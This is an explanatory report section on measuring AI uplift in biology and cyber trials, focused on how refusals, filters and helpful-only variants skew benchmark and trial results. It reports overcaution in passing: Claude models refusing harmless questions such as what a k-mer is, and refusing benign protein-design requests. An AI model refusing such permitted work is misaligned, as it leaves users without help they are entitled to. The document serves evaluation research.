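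Monitoring ability over time requires a constant method. If a company makes each helpful-only version in the same way and grades every test by the same rules, changes in the score should mostly reflect changes in ability. Scores from deployed models belong in a separate series.

The table gives the best pair of versions for each claim. For claims about inability and monitoring, a classifiers-off model is an acceptable substitute in the anchor study if the task is harmless and refusals are rare.

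| Claim | Benchmark variant | Anchor variant | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is unable to cause the harm | Helpful-only | Helpful-only | Give safeguards no credit |
| The deployed product poses an acceptable risk | Deployed, with each access tier tested separately | Deployed, with the same tier and filters, and participants free to try jailbreaks | Repeat when filters change, and don't credit the safeguards again |
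| The weights are safe to publish | Helpful-only, plus a version retrained for the dangerous subject | Helpful-only, and the retrained version if a secure trial is possible | Finish before release |
| Dangerous ability is rising or falling over time | Helpful-only, made and marked the same way each time | Helpful-only, repeated occasionally | Keep deployed scores in a separate, dated series |

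## Detecting and correcting a mismatch

Developers can seldom repeat a trial because it used the wrong version of a model. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. One pointed out that when reviewers ask why a study didn't test another model, testing it would mean recruiting a new group of participants. Rerunning the benchmark or re-examining the trial's records is much easier, and either can recover some of the information lost to a mismatch if certain assumptions hold. If they don't hold, a developer can still bound the estimate.

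### Noticing a mismatch

A mismatch can begin in the middle of a trial if the model changes. One interviewed expert, who was preparing a cyber security study, had started to see "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" and could no longer get the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues explain that if everyone in the model group gets the new version on the same day, the comparison with the control group may still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. If some participants get it before others, participants in the group no longer all receive the same treatment.

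Published accounts often give too little detail to reveal such a problem. Another expert said it was often hard to tell from a model card what an uplift study had involved, even whether participants had a day or a week. The interviews date from the summer of 2025, and only one of the 16 experts worked for an AI company, so developers may know of problems or remedies that did not come up in the interviews.

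Refusals can also vary without an announced update. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on a researcher's blog, reports that Claude Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short stretch of genetic sequence) in the same week that it freely discussed the genomics of disease-causing viruses. This is one user's experience, but trial organisers could check for the same thing cheaply by sending the same 100 harmless prompts to every model each morning and counting the refusals. A rise from 10% to 30% would be far too large to attribute to chance, and the organisers would know which day it happened.

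### Bridging runs

A bridging run tests two variants of one model on the same benchmark. It gives a direct estimate of $p$, the share of the model's ability that reaches the benchmark:

$$p = \frac{S_d}{S_h}$$

Here $S_d$ is the deployed version's score and $S_h$ is the helpful-only version's. In the earlier invented benchmark of 200 questions, the deployed version scored 45% with refusals marked wrong, and the true score was 60%. If a helpful-only version scores 60%, $p$ is 45/60, or 0.75. The developer can then use the helpful-only score in the fitted relation instead of the deployed version's.

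The run also measures the model's accuracy on the questions the deployed version refused, which neither marking rule could do. In the example, a helpful-only version would get 30 of the 60 refused questions right. A tester with little money could run only those 60 on the helpful-only version and add the 30 correct answers to the deployed version's 90, which also gives 60%. This shortcut fails if the deployed version gave vague answers instead of refusing, because the tester would not know to rerun those questions.

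A bridging run assumes that the two variants have the same underlying ability. If fine-tuning had lowered the helpful-only version's real skill by three points, the ratio would be 45/57, or 0.79, and the safeguards would look weaker than they were. The prompts, tools, marking and filters must match too. If the original score is months old, a new run of the deployed version might go through different filters, so testers should keep the original answers.

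The estimate of $p$ has some sampling error. If the helpful-only version gets right everything that the deployed version does, then $p$ is 90 out of 120, or 0.75, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.83.

Each model in the fit needs its own bridging run because safeguards differ widely between releases. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, refused more than twice as many harmless protein-design requests as Opus 4.5. When a deployed model refuses everything, as Claude Fable 5 did on the capture-the-flag exercises, $p$ is zero and can't be used as a divisor, so the developer has to use the helpful-only score itself. A developer that has retired the model and kept no helpful-only copy may have to drop that point from the fit.

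### Why a bridging run says little about participants

The value of $p$ from a bridging run isn't enough to correct the trial's result, because the run would give the same $p$ however much of the help participants eventually got in the trial. Suppose $p$ is 0.6 and a trial of the deployed model found 18 points of uplift. Dividing 18 by 0.6 gives a corrected figure of 30. But if participants reworded their refused questions and got 95% of the help, the true figure is about 19, and the correction overstates it by 11 points. If the refusals fell on the one step that participants couldn't manage alone, so that only 30% of the help got through, the true figure is 60.

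The value of $p$ depends on a benchmark's fixed questions, while $q$, the share of the model's help that reaches participants, depends on questions they choose and can ask again.

Measuring $q$ directly requires human participants. In a trial with harmless tasks, organisers could switch on the classifiers for a randomly chosen half of the model group and compare the halves. This might add little cost because, according to the post for METR, most of a trial's cost is fixed and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. However, splitting the group makes each comparison less precise.

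One interviewed expert suggested using phased product releases as natural experiments. The same idea would work for filters. If a company tightened a filter for some customers before others, for reasons unrelated to their skill, researchers could compare the two groups to estimate how much help the filter removed.

### Coding refusals in transcripts

After a trial ends, its saved conversations are the best evidence about $q$. For each refusal, researchers can record which step of the task it interrupted, whether a filter or the model itself produced it, and whether the participant soon got the answer elsewhere or gave up on the step.

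The volume of text is a serious obstacle. Hong and colleagues report that participants in the Active Site trial's model group averaged 23 prompts a day and attended about 37 sessions each. That comes to about 65,000 prompts for 77 people. A language model can screen them, but a person has to check its results.

A sensible check is to read a random sample of the exchanges that the screen passed as free of refusals. If staff read 600 and find no missed refusals, the true rate among the passed exchanges could still be as high as 0.5%, or about 325 refusals across the whole trial.

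Where refusals occur matters more than how many there are. A participant who gets twenty refusals on a side issue but finishes the task has lost less than one who abandons it after a single refusal. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that uplift studies should describe how an AI system changes what people do, instead of running formal tests of whether uplift occurred. Tracing the effect of refusals requires that kind of description, because a yes-or-no result can't separate them from other causes of failure, but a fitted relation still requires measuring uplift. Analyzing single steps also helps with the statistics. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that differences between the groups were easier to detect on individual tasks and subtasks, where success rates were closer to half.

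Transcripts do not show all the help that participants went without. A safe completion that leaves out a detail may look like an ordinary answer. If a participant meets one refusal and then avoids the subject for the rest of the trial, the transcript will show only one refusal.

### The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

Checking the records can show that a plausible explanation is wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report what researchers from SecureBio and RAND found in the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the Active Site trial, with a close look at the cloning task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to pick the right pieces from a bank of 17 DNA fragments and choose a suitable method for joining them. A person can make both choices at a computer, so a language model ought to be particularly useful.

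In the trial's original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested any materials were coded as having requested the right ones, so there was little sign of a problem at this stage. Only 12 went on to make the correct plasmids, which suggested that most of the others lacked hands-on skill.

Many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. The reanalysis therefore recoded everyone by the fragments recorded in their notebooks for their last attempt.

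| Stage of the cloning task | Participants who got this far |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the model group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Made the correct plasmids | 12 |

Among people with the right materials, 12 of 56 (21%) succeeded under the original coding and 12 of 29 (41%) under the new coding. Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate at the bench could be "as high as" 41%, since nobody can know whether the people with the wrong fragments would have failed there anyway. The 29 may also have been more careful participants to begin with.

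The researchers trace much of the trouble to bad advice from the models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, saying the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The internet group did about as well at cloning without the models' advice, so the mistakes may have cancelled out whatever help the models gave.

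Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The mid-2025 models were also much worse at handling poorly written prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore think a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

Removing refusals doesn't teach a model anything, so a helpful-only version of a mid-2025 model would probably have recommended the same wrong fragments. A developer who saw only the high benchmark scores and the low uplift might still have blamed refusals for the gap. If the developer had assumed that refusals held back 70% of the help, correcting for it would have more than tripled the estimated uplift without justification.

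The developer would also have missed a change in the fitted relation itself. If newer models give novices better advice, each point of benchmark score may bring more uplift than it did in 2025. A line fitted to the older models would then predict too little uplift, even if the developer used the same variant throughout.

Refusals may still have had some effect on the trial, because the notebooks record which fragments people used but not every reason they chose them.

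### Replaying refused prompts

A transcript shows that a model refused, but not what it would have answered. To find out, testers can send the refused prompt, along with the preceding conversation, to a helpful-only version of the same model and have specialists check whether the reply is correct. If it is, the model withheld something useful, but if not, the participant lost nothing from the refusal and may have avoided a failed experiment.

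The replay has to use the same model. bede.im describes asking six models one question about a chemical method for removing human cells from clinical samples before genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and an expert molecular biologist scored Opus 5 at 75% and the best open-weight answers at 85%. In a trial where participants could switch models freely, someone who got that refusal could have found a good answer elsewhere, but the comparison doesn't show what Opus 5.5 itself knew.

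Testers should also replay some prompts that the original model did answer. If the helpful-only version does worse than the original on these, its fine-tuning has probably damaged it, and its replies to the refused prompts will understate what the original could have done had it not refused. Running each prompt several times also helps, because the same model can answer correctly once and incorrectly the next time.

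Even a perfect replay covers only one turn of a conversation. If the participant had received an answer, they would have asked something different next, so the rest of the conversation can't be replayed. The method also assumes that the participant would have understood and used the answer.

Coding and replay can be used together to identify which refusals probably mattered. Suppose the transcripts contain refusals at 40 steps. On replay, the helpful-only model answers 25 of them correctly, but in 20 of those cases the participant had soon found the answer elsewhere. That leaves five steps where a refusal probably hindered the participant, far fewer than the 40 a simple count would suggest.

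### When participants do not receive the treatment

Medical trials have a similar problem when people assigned to a drug never take it. Statisticians usually begin by comparing the groups as assigned, whatever people actually took. They can then estimate the effect on those who took the drug because they were assigned to it:

$$U_r = \frac{D}{m - k}$$

Here $D$ is the difference in success rate between the groups as assigned, $m$ is the share of the treatment group that received the treatment, and $k$ is the share of the control group that also received it. Suppose 24% of a model group and 18% of an internet group succeed, so $D$ is 6 points. If refusals left a quarter of the model group without help, and nobody in the internet group used a model, then $m$ is 0.75 and $k$ is 0. The uplift among those who got help is 6/0.75, or 8 points.

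The formula assumes that being in the model group made no difference to people who did not receive the treatment. That is reasonable for patients who never took their pills, but not for people whose model refused a few questions, because they still got answers to all the others. If these people got half the benefit that everyone else did, the full benefit would be 6.9 points, not 8. Applying either figure to the whole group also assumes that the people who met refusals would have gained as much as the rest if the model had answered them.

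Leaving out the participants who met refusals would be worse. A beginner who never gets past growing cells has no reason to ask about producing a virus, so the participants who meet refusals may be the ones who got furthest. Dropping them would remove some of the strongest participants from only one group.

The cell culture result in the Active Site trial depended on which participants were analyzed. When everyone was counted in their assigned group, the model group's lead of 13.5 points fell just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% in the model group and 62.5% in the internet group, a significant difference. But this second analysis defines treatment by attendance, so a participant whose model refused questions every day would still have counted as fully treated. Hong and colleagues also checked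 whether people in the internet group had used AI tools. Four of the 76 admitted occasional use, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

This kind of adjustment cannot make the trial's main result positive. The model group did 1.4 points worse on the core sequence of three tasks. If refusals had kept ten of its 77 members from receiving the treatment, $m$ would be 0.87, and the estimate would go from −1.4 to −1.6. Dividing by $m$ magnifies both the estimate and its noise. Paskov and colleagues list adjustment for non-compliance among the useful analyses after a trial, but their interviewees saw it as a complement to good design, not a substitute for it.

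### Bounding the result

A developer who can't estimate how much refusals lowered the success rate can still calculate the largest and smallest possible effect. In the Active Site trial, four of the 77 people in the model group completed the core sequence. Suppose, for illustration, that refusals had stopped ten of the 73 who failed. Without refusals, the success rate would have been between 4 of 77 (about 5%), if all ten would have failed anyway, and 14 of 77 (about 18%), if all ten would have succeeded.

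| What would have happened to the ten | Successes | Success rate | Difference from the internet group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail anyway | 4 of 77 | 5.2% | −1.4 points |
| The six with a correct answer on replay succeed | 10 of 77 | 13.0% | +6.4 points |
| All succeed | 14 of 77 | 18.2% | +11.6 points |

The middle row shows how a replay could lower the upper bound. If the helpful-only model gets four of the ten refused questions wrong, those four people would probably have failed without the refusal too. Counting the other six as successes is still generous. If all ten had stopped while choosing DNA fragments, and had then done as well at the bench as the 29 people in the reanalysis who had the right plan, only about four would have made the plasmids, and even fewer would have completed the other two tasks.

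Calculating these bounds requires transcripts. Without them, evaluators could not rule out that refusals stopped all 73 people who failed, so the upper bound would be 100%. The bounds also assume that the coding identified everyone whom a refusal stopped, and that no refusal helped a participant by blocking bad advice. They do not account for sampling error, which is large in a trial with so few successes. Adding a 95% confidence interval at each end widens the range from 5.2–18.2% to about 2–28%.

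A wide range of estimates can still be enough for a decision. Suppose that in an anchor study, a model with a helpful-only score of 60 gave 18 points of uplift, and the transcripts show that it could have given up to 30 without refusals. A line through zero then has a slope between 0.3 and 0.5, which predicts 27 to 45 points of uplift for a new model that scores 90. If the developer runs a human trial whenever the forecast exceeds 25 points, it should run one for this model, however much refusals lowered the anchor study's result. For a new model that scores 70, the forecast is 21 to 35 points, which straddles the threshold. The developer should then use the upper figure, at least for an inability argument, because wrongly clearing a model is the worse mistake.

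### What to report

Most of this work would be unnecessary, or much easier, if benchmark runs and trials recorded which safeguards were active. Reporting standards do not yet ensure this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, covers benchmarks but explicitly excludes trials with human participants. The paper offers 33 guidelines for those trials and advises researchers to keep model versions fixed and monitor whether participants use the models as instructed. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves a study.

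The guidelines provide a template for stating a trial's result in one sentence, including the kind of AI access participants had. The description of access is a natural place to name the model variant. For the Active Site trial, the sentence might read: "Among 153 novices, access to mid-2025 models with classifiers off and refusal training probably on, compared with the internet alone, multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) over eight weeks." The organisers could remove the word "probably" by stating whether refusal training was on.

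Some details may be too sensitive to publish, such as refusal rates for particular pathogens. Paskov and colleagues suggest tiered access, in which approved readers see more than the public does. Each benchmark run and each trial should record at least the following:

- **Variant:** whether the model was deployed, classifiers-off or helpful-only, with the exact snapshot. For a helpful-only model, add how the developer made it and how often it still refuses.
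- **Active filters:** the classifiers, system instructions and account permissions in force, and whether another model could answer blocked requests.
- **Date:** the first and last day of testing, and any change to the model or its filters in between.
- **Refusal counts:** separate totals for the model and the filters. A trial should add how many participants met refusals, at which steps, and how many found the answer elsewhere.
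- **Scoring rule:** whether refusals count as wrong or drop out of the score, and how graders treat partial answers. A trial should state how it counts people who gave up after a refusal.
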